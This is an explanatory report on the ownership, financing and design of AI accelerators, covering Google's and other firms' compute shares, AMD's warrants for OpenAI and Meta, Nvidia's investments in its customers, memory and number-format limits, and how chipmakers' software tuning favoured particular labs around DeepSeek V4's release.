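The total of 71% is more reliable than the split between companies. Nvidia's statements limit how far the combined figure can be wrong, but Epoch AI had no recent analyst figures for 2025 and gave Amazon and Google equal shares partly because it lacked evidence to separate them. It extrapolated its AMD figures from 2024. Another weakness is that the unit of measurement ignores memory and software, so two chips with the same arithmetic rate can perform quite differently in use.

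Google owns the most AI computing power, even though it buys far fewer Nvidia chips than Microsoft. At the end of 2025, it had about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Its own TPUs made up almost 4 million of those. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rent abroad. The remaining owners, including specialist clouds such as CoreWeave, Elon Musk's xAI, and every other company, university and government, held about 24% combined, roughly the same share as Google.

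### What can everyone else get?

OpenAI and Anthropic are among the biggest users of compute, but they rent almost all of it. Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that OpenAI's compute comes mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic's from Google and Amazon. Ownership figures therefore understate how much compute these labs can use. Their reliance on renting may change, since Google's partner Broadcom planned to sell some TPUs directly to customers such as Anthropic.

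A cloud company has to pay for buildings and chips before it can rent them out, so it prefers customers who sign multi-year contracts. In November 2025 Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft. A contract that size gives the lab a claim on chips that haven't been made yet, but the lab still owes the money if demand for its models falls.

Renting also makes a lab depend on a competitor. Google develops its own frontier models and has to divide its TPUs between them and its cloud customers. A contract protects the capacity a lab already rents, but it can't force the provider to offer more when both are short of chips. Renting from several providers reduces this risk but takes extra engineering work, which large labs can pay for.

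Start-ups have less to offer cloud companies because they rarely know how much compute they will need in three years, and cloud companies have little reason to trust their forecasts. A start-up can rent chips for a few hours or months, but it pays more per hour and has no claim on capacity that a larger customer wants. An investor with its own chips can solve this problem by supplying compute, usually in exchange for a stake in the start-up.

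Universities and smaller countries have far less computing power than the largest technology companies. If Google's 5 million H100-equivalents were a quarter of the world's total at the end of 2025, the total was about 20 million. A university with 1,000 H100s would have owned 0.005% of that. A government that bought 100,000 would have owned 0.5%, enough for serious research and many public services but about a fiftieth of Google's stock. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the remaining owners, so its data doesn't show how much universities or particular governments hold. A country doesn't necessarily control the chips in data centres within its borders, because a foreign cloud company may own them and decide who uses them.

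### AMD pays its customers in shares

AMD offered OpenAI and Meta stakes in the company in return for large orders. It gave each a warrant, a contract that lets the holder buy shares at a fixed price, in this case one cent per share.

The warrant for OpenAI covers 160 million shares, according to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), the filing in which AMD announced the deal. To receive them all, OpenAI has to meet several conditions by 5 October 2030:

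- **Purchases:** The first group of shares vests, meaning that OpenAI earns it, after AMD delivers one gigawatt of MI450-series GPUs. The last requires purchases of six gigawatts.
- **Share price:** AMD's shares must reach a series of targets that end at $600.
- **Other conditions:** OpenAI must also meet technical and commercial requirements before it can use the warrant.

Only the order for the first gigawatt is binding. OpenAI can stop there, but it would lose the remaining shares. AMD blacked out the exact schedule, so outsiders don't know how many shares come with each gigawatt or what the technical requirements are.

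OpenAI can earn shares on chips bought by authorized third parties as well as on chips it buys itself, which matters because it rents most of its compute. Shan and colleagues expect OpenAI to be the main user of the AMD racks that Microsoft is buying. If AMD has authorized Microsoft, OpenAI could earn shares on those purchases.

Meta's warrant has nearly the same terms, according to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2026). It also covers 160 million shares at one cent each, with a binding commitment for the first of six gigawatts and a final share-price target of $600. It expires in February 2031, and purchases by third parties count only if they are solely for Meta's benefit.

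OpenAI can even avoid paying the one cent. The contract lets it give up a few shares instead, using the formula

shares received = shares in the warrant × (market price − 0.01) ÷ market price

At $600, OpenAI would give up about 2,667 of its 160 million shares and pay no cash. The rest would be worth $96 billion.

Shan and colleagues call this a rebate of up to 105%. The percentage compares the value of the shares with what the customer spends on the chips:

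rebate = value of the shares ÷ spending on six gigawatts

A value of $96 billion gives 105% if the chips cost about $91 billion, or $15.2 billion a gigawatt. AMD hasn't published the price, but its finance chief, Jean Hu, told investors to expect "significant double-digit billions of dollars per gigawatt" from the Meta deal, according to MarketBeat. The rebate changes a lot with the price:

| Price per gigawatt | Spending on 6 gigawatts | Rebate at $600 a share |
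|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $60 billion | 160% |
| $15.2 billion | $91 billion | 105% |
| $20 billion | $120 billion | 80% |
| $30 billion | $180 billion | 53% |

Fortune (2026) put the Meta deal at up to $100 billion, which would make the rebate 96%. SemiAnalysis' figure is therefore plausible, but it describes the best case for the customer. OpenAI and Meta have to pay for the chips first and may get the shares years later. If AMD's share price misses its targets, they will have paid much closer to full price.

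AMD's other shareholders pay for the two warrants by owning a smaller share of the company. AMD had 1.63 billion shares in April 2026, according to AMD (2026), so the warrants together would give OpenAI and Meta about 16% of the company once the new shares were issued. Other shareholders may still gain if the orders raise AMD's value enough to offset this dilution. AMD's shares rose over 9% before the market opened on the day of the Meta announcement.

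Neither Meta nor OpenAI had earned any AMD shares by 26 September 2026, according to International Business Times' *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion* (2026). The $1.1 billion is an accounting charge that AMD recorded for the warrants in the third quarter, when it began shipping the new accelerators. AMD's share price has risen above $600 at least once, Insider Monkey's *AMD Crossed $600, So Does Meta Get 160 Million AMD Shares* reports, but Meta must also buy the chips to earn its shares. AMD's stock closed at about $484 on 3 November.

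### Nvidia buys shares in its customers

Nvidia, by contrast, takes stakes in its customers, as ABI Research points out. In September 2025 it announced a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems. In February 2026 OpenAI announced a $30 billion investment from Nvidia as part of a larger funding round. Nvidia also agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. The same announcement included Anthropic's $30 billion contract with Microsoft for computing capacity, which Microsoft was to supply with Nvidia systems.

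The Anthropic deal shows how money can return to Nvidia. Nvidia buys shares in Anthropic, Anthropic pays Microsoft for computing time, and Microsoft buys chips from Nvidia. But Anthropic owes Microsoft $30 billion and Nvidia promised to invest at most $10 billion, so at least $20 billion has to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors.

Nvidia has since made many more such investments. It put $58.1 billion into the shares of AI companies in nine months, nearly twelve times as much as a year earlier (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*). In October, Nvidia promised $3 billion and AMD $1 billion for a share sale by Meta (Dina, 2026, *AMD to invest $1bn in Meta as its Helios racks start running*). Meta had little need for the money, since investors asked for about five times as many shares as it was selling.

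### Is the demand real?

Critics call these deals circular financing. They argue that a chipmaker funding its customers is partly buying its own products, so its sales overstate how much others are willing to pay for AI. If the customers fail to earn enough from their models, the chipmaker loses sales and its investments fall in value at the same time. An analyst quoted by Osmonbekov calls Nvidia "double exposed" for this reason.

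Nvidia's accounts allow a rough test of the first charge. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to October 2026, up 110% from about $51 billion a year earlier. If quarterly revenue never fell below $51 billion in between, data-centre sales over the nine months to October came to at least $210 billion. Even if every dollar of the $58.1 billion of investments came back as a chip order, that would be at most 28% of those sales, so most of them must have had other funding.

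The calculation may still understate Nvidia's influence. A lab with new capital can borrow more, and a cloud company can borrow against the lab's rental contract. If companies borrowed two dollars for every dollar Nvidia invested, its $58.1 billion could support about $174 billion of spending. Not all of that would go on Nvidia's chips, and some of the companies would have found money elsewhere. But if Nvidia invested less, its sales could fall by more than the cut in investment.

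The usual defence is that suppliers should share the risk of a very expensive project. A lab must commit to compute years before it knows what its models will earn, and a chipmaker with plenty of cash can bear some of that uncertainty. AMD makes a similar case for its warrant, which it says will "further align strategic interests" with Meta.

This defence fits Nvidia better than AMD. Nvidia pays cash at the start and loses it if the lab fails, so it carries part of the risk. AMD's warrants cost its shareholders most when its share price is high and little when the price collapses. In a slump, OpenAI and Meta would have the chips but few or no AMD shares, just when a discount would help them most.

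## How does a chip's design decide which models run well on it?

Peak arithmetic speed is a poor guide to how fast an accelerator will run a particular model. Its memory, number formats and links to other chips matter as much, and the bottleneck differs from model to model.

A model's arithmetic is nearly all matrix multiplication, in which the chip multiplies a grid of weights by a grid of numbers representing the input. An ordinary processor core fetches a few numbers, multiplies them and stores the results. A matrix unit loads a block of each grid and does all the multiplications for those blocks together, so it uses each number many times each time it fetches it.

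The drawback is inflexibility. A unit 128 columns wide leaves half its circuits idle on a matrix 64 columns wide, so model designers tend to choose layer sizes that fill the units. Other kinds of arithmetic gain little from these units. Nvidia's specification for Rubin gives 17.5 petaFLOPS (a petaFLOPS is 10¹⁵ operations a second) for matrices of 8-bit numbers, but 0.033, about 1/530 as much, for the 64-bit arithmetic that many scientific simulations need.

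Even language models do some work outside the matrix units. In the attention step, the model weighs how much each earlier token (a word or part of a word) matters to the current one, which requires computing many exponentials. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports that Rubin computes 16-bit exponentials twice as fast as its predecessor so that these calculations delay the matrix units less. AMD's MI455X adds a circuit for tanh, a function some networks use between layers. Its predecessor needed several ordinary operations to compute tanh, according to xpu.pub's *Ain’t Too Proud*.

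### Why memory limits text generation

A matrix unit can work only on numbers that have arrived from memory. The roofline rule combines the two limits:

speed = the lesser of (peak arithmetic) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Operations per byte is the amount of arithmetic the chip does for each byte it reads. If it is low, memory sets the speed and some of the matrix units sit idle. Memory stops being the limit at

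threshold = peak arithmetic ÷ memory bandwidth

By early November 2026, Nvidia had lowered Rubin's memory bandwidth from 22 to 19.2 terabytes a second and left its arithmetic speed unchanged, according to PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*. That is about 9.4 gigabits a second per connection instead of 10.7, and it returns AMD's bandwidth lead to 21%.

| Chip | Peak arithmetic, 8-bit | Memory bandwidth | Threshold |
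|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI455X | 20 petaFLOPS | 23.3 TB/s | 858 operations per byte |
| Nvidia Rubin, at launch | 17.5 petaFLOPS | 22 TB/s | 795 operations per byte |
| Nvidia Rubin, November 2026 | 17.5 petaFLOPS | 19.2 TB/s | 911 operations per byte |

Text generation falls far below these thresholds. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each one the chip has to read the model's weights again. An 8-bit weight takes up one byte, and the chip does two operations with it, a multiplication and an addition. At two operations per byte, the MI455X reaches

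23.3 trillion bytes a second × 2 = 46.6 trillion operations a second,

or 0.23% of its peak. Rubin reaches 0.22%. If the model has 100 billion weights, a single user can get at most 233 tokens a second from the MI455X and 192 from Rubin, and more matrix units wouldn't help.

Serving many users together helps because the chip can read each weight once and apply it to everyone's next token. With a hundred users, the chip does 200 operations per byte. The MI455X would need about 430 users at once to keep all its matrix units busy, and Rubin about 456. But larger batches slow each user's answer, and the chip has to store and read a separate record of every conversation, called the KV cache. With long conversations, the caches can fill the memory well before the batch is large enough.

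Reading a prompt demands much less of the chip's memory than writing an answer. The chip processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, so a prompt of 8,000 tokens requires about 16,000 operations per byte read from memory, and the speed of arithmetic becomes the limit. Training also processes many tokens at once. Because reading and writing have different limits, large services often use one group of chips to read prompts and another to write answers, as Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) explain in *InferenceX v2*.

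The MI455X's theoretical maximum speed is 14% higher than Rubin's for reading prompts and 21% higher for writing responses. Software determines how close each chip gets to its maximum.

### Number formats

Numbers stored in fewer bits take less memory and bandwidth, and the matrix units can multiply more of them at once. Rubin reaches 4 petaFLOPS with 16-bit numbers, 17.5 with 8-bit (FP8) and 35 with 4-bit (FP4). A lab that can't get its model to work below 16 bits gets less than a quarter of the chip's 8-bit speed.

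Advertised speeds can be misleading. xpu.pub compares 40 petaFLOPS of FP4 for AMD's MI455X with 50 for Nvidia's Rubin, but Nvidia labels the 50 a "sparse specification" in a footnote, meaning that it applies when two of every four values are zero and can be skipped. AMD's figure is twice its ordinary FP8 rate, so it probably doesn't depend on sparsity. Without sparsity, Rubin's figure is 35 petaFLOPS, below the MI455X's 40.

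Four bits give only 16 codes. In FP4 they stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with a plus or minus sign. To fit real weights onto such a coarse grid, the chip multiplies each small block of numbers by a shared scale, and the rival formats differ in how they store it:

- **MXFP4**, an open industry standard, has one scale for every 32 numbers, and the scale must be a power of two. It needs 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits per weight.
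- **NVFP4**, Nvidia's format, has one scale for every 16 numbers, and the scale can be a fraction such as 1.25 times a power of two. It needs 4 + 8/16 = 4.5 bits per weight, plus one more scale for the whole matrix.

Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.9. The largest 4-bit value is 6, so the ideal scale is 0.15. MXFP4 has to use either 0.125, which cuts off everything above 0.75, or 0.25, which makes the steps between values much coarser. NVFP4 can use 0.156, which is close to the ideal.

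NVFP4 is fast becoming the usual format for 4-bit models, according to Shan and colleagues. AMD's MI355X supports only MXFP4 for 4-bit numbers, so its users have to convert an NVFP4 model or run it at higher precision. AMD's newer MI455X supports both formats.

Rubin also supports a format that AMD's chips lack. It stores each weight as a 3-bit number that picks one of eight values from a table shared by 512 weights. Including the table, that comes to 3.125 bits per weight. Ibarra and colleagues apply it to Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion weights. In NVFP4 the weights fill about 1,575 gigabytes and need six Rubin GPUs, while in the new format they fill 1,094 gigabytes and fit on four. AMD also needs only four chips with ordinary NVFP4, because each MI455X has 432 gigabytes of memory to Rubin's 288. AMD's approach uses more HBM, which is scarce, while Nvidia's may reduce accuracy,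 since NVFP4 adjusts its scale every 16 weights and the new format uses one table for 512.

### Why do mixture-of-experts models need so many linked chips?

Many of the largest models are mixture-of-experts models. In most of their layers, a small router sends each token to only a few of the layer's many sub-networks, called experts, so the model can have an enormous number of weights and still do little arithmetic per token.

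This makes the memory problem worse. If a layer has 256 experts and each token goes to eight of them, the average expert receives only one token in 32. The system would have to serve about 14,600 users at once to give each expert the 456 tokens needed to keep Rubin's matrix units busy. Each GPU would then have to hold the KV caches of more than 1,800 users if the system had eight GPUs, or about 200 if it had 72.

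A larger group also avoids duplicate copies of the model. DeepSeek R1 has about 670 billion weights. Nine separate servers with eight GPUs each would hold nine copies, or 84 billion weights per GPU. If 72 GPUs share one copy, each holds about nine billion, reads far less for each token and has more room for KV caches. (Operators usually copy part of the model to every GPU, so the real saving is smaller.)

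The drawback is heavy traffic between the chips. In each of these layers, every GPU has to send tokens to the GPUs that hold the chosen experts and then collect the results. DeepSeek estimates in its V4 paper that overlapping this traffic with the arithmetic could make the layers up to 1.92 times as fast. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) infers from this estimate that a simple implementation spends close to half its time on communication.

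The size of the scale-up domain, the group of chips linked fast enough to work almost as one processor, therefore matters a great deal. In Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack, the domain contains 72 GPUs, each able to send 900 gigabytes a second to the others. Nvidia's ordinary B200 servers have the same links but only eight GPUs. Beyond the server, data has to cross an InfiniBand or Ethernet network at 50–100 gigabytes a second per GPU.

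AMD's accelerators also worked in groups of eight until the MI455X, which comes in a 72-GPU rack called Helios. Each chip's links carry 3.6 terabytes a second, counting both directions. Rubin's links matched that until Nvidia cut their speed to 3 terabytes a second, along with the chip's memory bandwidth. AMD's signals are weaker. According to Shan and colleagues' article on AMD, about 85% of the links in Meta's racks need an extra chip to restore the signal, which adds cost, power and assembly work.

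### Racks against servers

Patel and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis measured the benefit of the larger domain by running DeepSeek R1 on GB200 racks and B200 servers, which use the same generation of GPU. When each user received 60 tokens a second, a GPU in the rack produced just under three times as many tokens as a B200. At 130 tokens a second, the rack had almost no advantage and cost more per token. Each chip serves fewer users at the higher speed, so the job is small enough for a single server's eight GPUs.

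The tests used random text and switched off prefix caching, which lets a real service reuse its work when several prompts begin the same way. These choices make the absolute costs too high, but they affect both systems, so the ratio of their costs is probably more reliable. The servers communicated over InfiniBand. Nvidia supplied the newest machines, and its engineers helped tune the settings.

The gap was larger with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Soon after the model's release, a GB200 rack performed up to five times as well as a B200 set-up when answers were slow. This comparison is rougher because engineers had had only days to tune either system.

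AMD disputes how Nvidia presented results from the same benchmark. Nvidia showed its newer GB300 rack running in FP4 next to an older Nvidia generation running in FP8, so part of its 50-fold gain in tokens per watt came from the number format. AMD's *The Many Aspects of Inference Performance* (2026) says the MI355X often matches or beats the GB300 rack when both use the same operating modes. Patel and colleagues agree that AMD was competitive with Nvidia's eight-GPU servers in FP8. But AMD fell well behind when they combined FP4 with the methods for spreading a model over many GPUs, as the big labs do. They blame AMD's software for much of the gap.

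### How do TPUs and Trainium differ from GPUs?

A GPU contains many small processors, each with its own matrix unit, and can switch quickly between different kinds of work, a flexibility that comes from its origins in computer graphics. Google's TPU has a few much larger matrix units. Each is a grid of simple multipliers that pass numbers directly to their neighbours, so the chip accesses memory less often. Software called a compiler plans most of the data movement before the program runs. Amazon's Trainium uses a similar design. The TPU and Trainium suit large, regular matrix multiplications and tend to do worse when the shape of the work changes from moment to moment.

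Google lists the TPUv7 at about 4.6 petaFLOPS in FP8 and 7.4 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, which gives a threshold of about 620 operations per byte. Amazon lists Trainium3 at about 2.5 petaFLOPS and 4.9 terabytes a second, which gives a threshold of about 510. Both chips reach full speed with smaller batches than Rubin needs, but it takes several of them to match Rubin's bandwidth. Both date from 2025, so the MI355X, with 8 terabytes a second, is a fairer comparison than Rubin.

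The networks connecting the chips differ more than the chips themselves. Nvidia's racks use switches, so data can travel between any two of the 72 GPUs through a single switch. Google connects each TPU directly to its neighbours in a three-dimensional grid of up to 9,216 TPUv7s. This works extremely well for training methods in which chips exchange data mostly with their neighbours, but tokens sent to an expert on a distant chip have to pass through other chips. Amazon has moved towards switches and connects up to 144 Trainium3s.

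TPUs and Trainium also have separate circuits for communication, while Nvidia's GPUs use some of their computing units for it. Ibarra and colleagues put the delay on Blackwell's links at several times that on TPU and Trainium links. Rubin shortens the delay by sending fewer messages back and forth. Delay matters most when a model has to answer quickly, because the chips then exchange small amounts of data very often. SemiAnalysis's benchmark had no TPU results in July 2026, so it isn't clear how much these differences matter in practice.

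### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software rather than because they are better. Neural networks are Hooker's main example. Researchers had worked out the key methods by the late 1980s, but the field remained marginal until they began training networks on GPUs, chips developed for video games. Hooker also warned that specialized chips make it more expensive to try unusual ideas. For example, capsule networks, an alternative way to recognize images, relied on operations that ran slowly on both GPUs and TPUs.

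The argument is hard to prove because nobody can rerun the history of the field with different chips, but parts of it can be tested against recent models.

Mixture-of-experts models are evidence against a strong version of Hooker's argument, in which hardware decides which ideas succeed. The idea dates from 1991 and fits poorly on eight-GPU servers, but labs adopted it before 72-GPU racks arrived. Hooker's argument still partly holds, since Google researchers trained several of the first very large mixture-of-experts models on TPUs, which already had large scale-up domains (groups of chips joined by fast links). The experts also use ordinary matrix multiplications, so the idea needed better connections between chips but no new kind of arithmetic.

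Hardware support for a technique doesn't guarantee that labs will use it. Nvidia's Ampere chips could skip zeros among a model's weights, but according to Ibarra and colleagues nobody used the feature, because labs would have had to prune their models and retrain them. Nvidia's Rubin chips instead skip zeros among the numbers passing through the model, which requires no retraining. Nvidia has published no data on how this affects accuracy.

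DeepSeek's models fit Hooker's account better. DeepSeek trained R1 with extra parts that predict several tokens ahead, and the chip checks those predictions in one pass. This does more arithmetic for each byte the chip reads, which adds little time when memory speed is the main limit. In Patel and colleagues' FP4 tests, the method cut the cost of a million tokens from 25.1 cents to 5.7. It would save far less on a chip with much more memory bandwidth relative to its arithmetic capacity.

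DeepSeek V4 shrinks the KV cache about 50-fold for inputs of a million tokens. DeepSeek designed the model partly for Huawei's Ascend chips, but it also ran well on Nvidia's from the day it was released. Every accelerator is short of memory bandwidth, so a design that saves bandwidth on one will usually save it on the others.

The lottery therefore seems to favour a whole class of chip more than any one brand, and the brands' chips are becoming more alike. AMD's MI455X handles threads in groups of 32, as Nvidia's GPUs do, and copies Nvidia's method of moving data without occupying the computing units. xpu.pub expects this to make switching to AMD easier. The similarity doesn't help a researcher whose method doesn't reduce to low-precision matrix multiplication, because no large supplier is building chips for such methods.

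Something similar can happen inside a single company. Most of the MI455X chips that Meta has ordered are a special version with half the computing dies and half the memory stacks, which are also shorter. Meta's recommendation teams, whose models choose posts and adverts, wanted more CPU power for each GPU. They settled the design before Meta set up TBD Lab, its group for large language models. According to Shan and colleagues, TBD Lab has no interest in this version.

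## How can a chipmaker's software work favour particular labs?

Over 26 days in the spring of 2026, AMD's engineers made DeepSeek V4 Pro run 14 to 19 times as fast on the same MI355X chips by changing only the software and the number format. A lab whose model gets this much attention can serve many more users without buying more chips, so a chipmaker's choice of which models to work on can favour particular labs.

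### What do the engineers tune?

A model is a long sequence of operations, such as multiplying two matrices, rescaling the result or picking out its largest values. The chip carries out each operation with a kernel, a small program that splits the work among the chip's processing units and schedules the movement of data. Engineers tune kernels for each type of chip, because chips differ in how much fast memory they have beside the matrix units, how many threads run together and which number formats they support. A kernel that is fast on one chip can be slow on another or fail to run.

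One of the most useful techniques is fusion, which combines several operations in one kernel. Suppose a model applies three simple operations to a gigabyte of data. Three separate kernels each read the data from memory and write it back. A fused kernel reads it once, does all three operations and writes only the final result:

separate kernels: 3 × (1 GB read + 1 GB written) = 6 GB

fused kernel: 1 GB read + 1 GB written = 2 GB

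The MI355X's memory moves 8 terabytes a second, so the separate kernels need at least 0.75 milliseconds and the fused kernel needs at least 0.25 milliseconds for the same arithmetic.

Real gains can be larger. LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* (2026) describes how the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for running models, fused the steps that compress V4's KV cache. The new kernel makes two trips to memory instead of five and can run more than ten times as fast as a simple version. The developers of vLLM, a rival program, report speed-ups of between 1.4 and 20 times from three other fusions. DeepSeek's own fused kernel moves data between V4's experts while it does the arithmetic. It is usually 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as good unfused code, according to the lab's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

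A faster kernel speeds up the whole model only in proportion to the time the model spent on it:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

Here p is the kernel's share of the running time and s is its speed-up. If a kernel takes 10% of the time and becomes 15 times as fast, the model speeds up by only about 10%. Engineers therefore have to work through dozens of kernels, and a new model design can make much of their earlier work useless.

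The kernels run inside an inference engine, which groups users' requests, manages their KV caches and chooses a kernel for each operation. vLLM and SGLang are open source and support several makers' chips. Nvidia has its own engine, TensorRT-LLM, and AMD has ATOM. When an engine has no suitable kernel for a chip, it can often use general-purpose code from PyTorch, the standard library for neural networks, instead. The model still gives correct answers, but sometimes too slowly to be useful.

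### Why does Nvidia get more tuning?

CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, includes compilers, tools and libraries of ready-made kernels. Most labs already have Nvidia chips, so developers usually write for CUDA first. This gives other labs a reason to buy Nvidia chips too.

DeepSeek, for example, tested V4's fused expert kernel on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, but released the CUDA version as open source. vLLM's first release for V4 was mainly for Nvidia GPUs, and in June its developers still had AMD support on their to-do list, according to Shan and colleagues. Nvidia didn't have to pay for all this work, because outside developers did much of it for their own users.

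AMD's engineers are also short of AMD chips. Shan and colleagues reported in July that AMD was adding about 8,000 GPUs for development and testing during 2026, but that its developers would still have less than a tenth of the stable capacity of Nvidia's. Managers had also moved machines from the team working on vLLM. The problem will grow with the MI455X, which has a different instruction set from the MI355X, so engineers need separate kernels and tests for each. Nvidia's Rubin is much closer to its predecessor.

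### How can a lab get special treatment?

The simplest advantage a chipmaker can give a lab is time. AI developers usually show major models to Nvidia and AMD before release so that the chipmakers can prepare their software, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia, sources say* (2026). Nvidia helped vLLM support DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp on Blackwell chips the day the model was released in September 2025 (vLLM, 2025). If tuning takes a month, a lab that shares its model a month early can have it running at full speed at launch. Early access to hardware also gives a lab a head start, since a lab that knows a future chip's details can choose layer sizes and number formats to suit it.

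A chipmaker can also lend its engineers to a lab. In January 2026 the chairman of the US House Select Committee on China wrote that Nvidia staff had helped DeepSeek train its V3 model more efficiently. The letter quotes Nvidia records that credit an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware" and put the full training run at 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. The committee had a reason to stress Nvidia's role, because it was arguing that Nvidia had helped a Chinese military supplier. The quoted records don't show how much Nvidia contributed and how much DeepSeek did itself.

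Meta has gone further and had chips and systems adapted to its needs. Nvidia's standard GB200 rack has one CPU for every two GPUs, while Meta's version has one for each GPU, according to slides from the chip conference Hot Chips (2025). SemiAnalysis explains that Meta's recommendation systems need CPUs to store huge tables of numbers describing users and posts, and to prepare the data. Meta started work on the system with Nvidia very early, according to Wccftech's *Meta’s Catalina Pod AI System Couples NVIDIA’s Blackwell GB200 NVL72*.

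AMD (2026) describes its half-sized MI455X as "optimized for Meta's workloads", though the chip suits only Meta's recommendation systems and not its large language models.

A lab gains the most lasting advantage by influencing the design of future chips. In November 2025 Nvidia and Anthropic agreed to work together on design and engineering, both to tune Anthropic's models for Nvidia's chips and to optimize "future NVIDIA architectures for Anthropic workloads" (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic also committed to use up to a gigawatt of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expected "an order of magnitude speed up" for Claude, Anthropic's model, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic Forge ‘Dream Come True’ AI Alliance*, but the companies' announcement gives no figure.

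Anthropic will probably benefit from the tuning years before it benefits from the new designs. TSMC's chairman allows three to five years for a complex chip, so an architecture that Nvidia began in November 2025 would arrive between late 2028 and late 2030, though Nvidia could make smaller changes to chips already in development.

A lab can also try to influence every chipmaker at once. DeepSeek's V4 report includes advice to hardware makers, such as how much link bandwidth a chip needs and why it should have spare power for when its arithmetic, memory and network are all busy. Any chipmaker can use the advice, so DeepSeek gains no exclusive advantage, but chips that follow it would suit DeepSeek's models.

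### What happened when DeepSeek released V4?

On 25 February 2026 Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek had not shown V4 to Nvidia or AMD but had given it to Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, who had a head start of several weeks. Nvidia and AMD declined to comment, DeepSeek and Huawei didn't respond, and Reuters couldn't establish DeepSeek's reason.

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April, in a Pro version with 1.6 trillion weights and a Flash version with 284 billion. Within hours, Huawei said in a livestream that its whole line of Ascend systems was "fully adapted" to run the model. Chow and Chen report in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* that Huawei credited close collaboration before the release.

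The best independent record of the first weeks comes from InferenceX, an open-source benchmark run by SemiAnalysis. The firm sells data on chip shipments and running costs to the industry, and its article on the V4 results advertises those products. OpenAI, Microsoft and Oracle support the benchmark, Nvidia engineers helped with the first-day tests, and the cloud company CoreWeave lent two of Nvidia's newest racks. These ties call for caution, but the benchmark's code and settings are public, so AMD or anyone else with the chips can repeat the tests.

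Nvidia's chips ran V4 Pro well in vLLM and SGLang on the day it was released, but engineers still found ways to make it run faster. At 50 tokens a second per user, B200s running vLLM produced about 300,000 tokens a second per megawatt at release and nearly 500,000 by 5 June.

Shan and colleagues also concluded that Huawei's chips worked on the first day. They based this largely on Huawei's own technical guide and benchmark figures, and on a recording of the chip's activity. In June they were still preparing a direct comparison with Nvidia. DeepSeek ran part of its public service on Huawei chips from the start, which is a stronger sign that the chips worked.

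AMD's MI355X could run V4 Pro, but each user got only one or two tokens a second, slower than most people read. Most of the model's expert weights are 4-bit, a format AMD's software couldn't yet handle, so testers had to use a larger 8-bit version. Many operations fell back on PyTorch. AMD's own engine, ATOM, was somewhat faster but could serve only one user at a time.

AMD's engineers then made 31 performance improvements to a separate version of SGLang. SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang* puts the gain at 110-fold in 26 days, from 20.4 to 2,256 tokens a second per GPU. That compares eight simultaneous requests in the first test with 256 in the last, and larger batches produce more tokens on any chip. With equal numbers of requests, the gain is smaller but still very large:

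| Simultaneous requests on eight GPUs | Tokens per second per GPU, 25 April (8-bit) | Tokens per second per GPU, 21 May (4-bit) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20.4 | 348.2 | 17 times |
| 32 | 42.0 | 811.7 | 19 times |
| 64 | 67.4 | 959.6 | 14 times |

With eight requests, each user's speed rose from 2.4 to about 42 tokens a second.

Users who installed the standard version of SGLang didn't get these speeds. By 22 May its developers had merged only the first part of AMD's work, and SemiAnalysis expected the standard version to be about a tenth as fast.

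Nvidia's B200 was still four to five times as fast in late May when each user received 15–30 tokens a second. SemiAnalysis blames software, since the MI355X has 12% more peak arithmetic speed, the same memory bandwidth and 60% more memory. The B200 does have faster links to other chips, and DeepSeek's advice to chipmakers offers a way to check how much they matter. For V4 Pro, a chip can hide all the traffic between experts behind its arithmetic if

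peak arithmetic ÷ link bandwidth ≤ 6,144 operations per byte.

With 8-bit arithmetic, the B200 comes to 5,000, which is within the limit of 6,144, while the MI355X exceeds it at about 8,740. If the overlap worked perfectly, the MI355X's links would make the expert layers only about 1.4 times slower (8,740 ÷ 6,144), even with the chip running at peak speed. That is far too little to explain a four- or five-fold gap, so software probably accounts for most of it.

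In June, AMD (2026) said that the MI355X running ATOM matched or beat Nvidia's B200 and B300 at most speeds. InferenceX hadn't yet accepted that result, and the comparison used vLLM on the Nvidia chips. Shan and colleagues also say that no customer was using ATOM in production, so few users would have seen the improvement.

### A fault in Nvidia's own engine

Nvidia's own engine, TensorRT-LLM, did worse than the open-source ones. One of its fused kernels worked only for models whose internal vectors have 4,096 numbers, so it suited V4 Flash but not V4 Pro, whose vectors have 7,168. At first a safety check stopped the program with an error message. According to Shan and colleagues, Nvidia's engineers removed the check without changing the kernel, so the program ran and produced corrupt output.

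The fault lasted more than a week for users who didn't know to switch off the fused kernel. SemiAnalysis wrote the fix, and Nvidia took another few days to approve it. By June TensorRT-LLM was faster than the open-source engines at large batch sizes.

### How much did early access matter?

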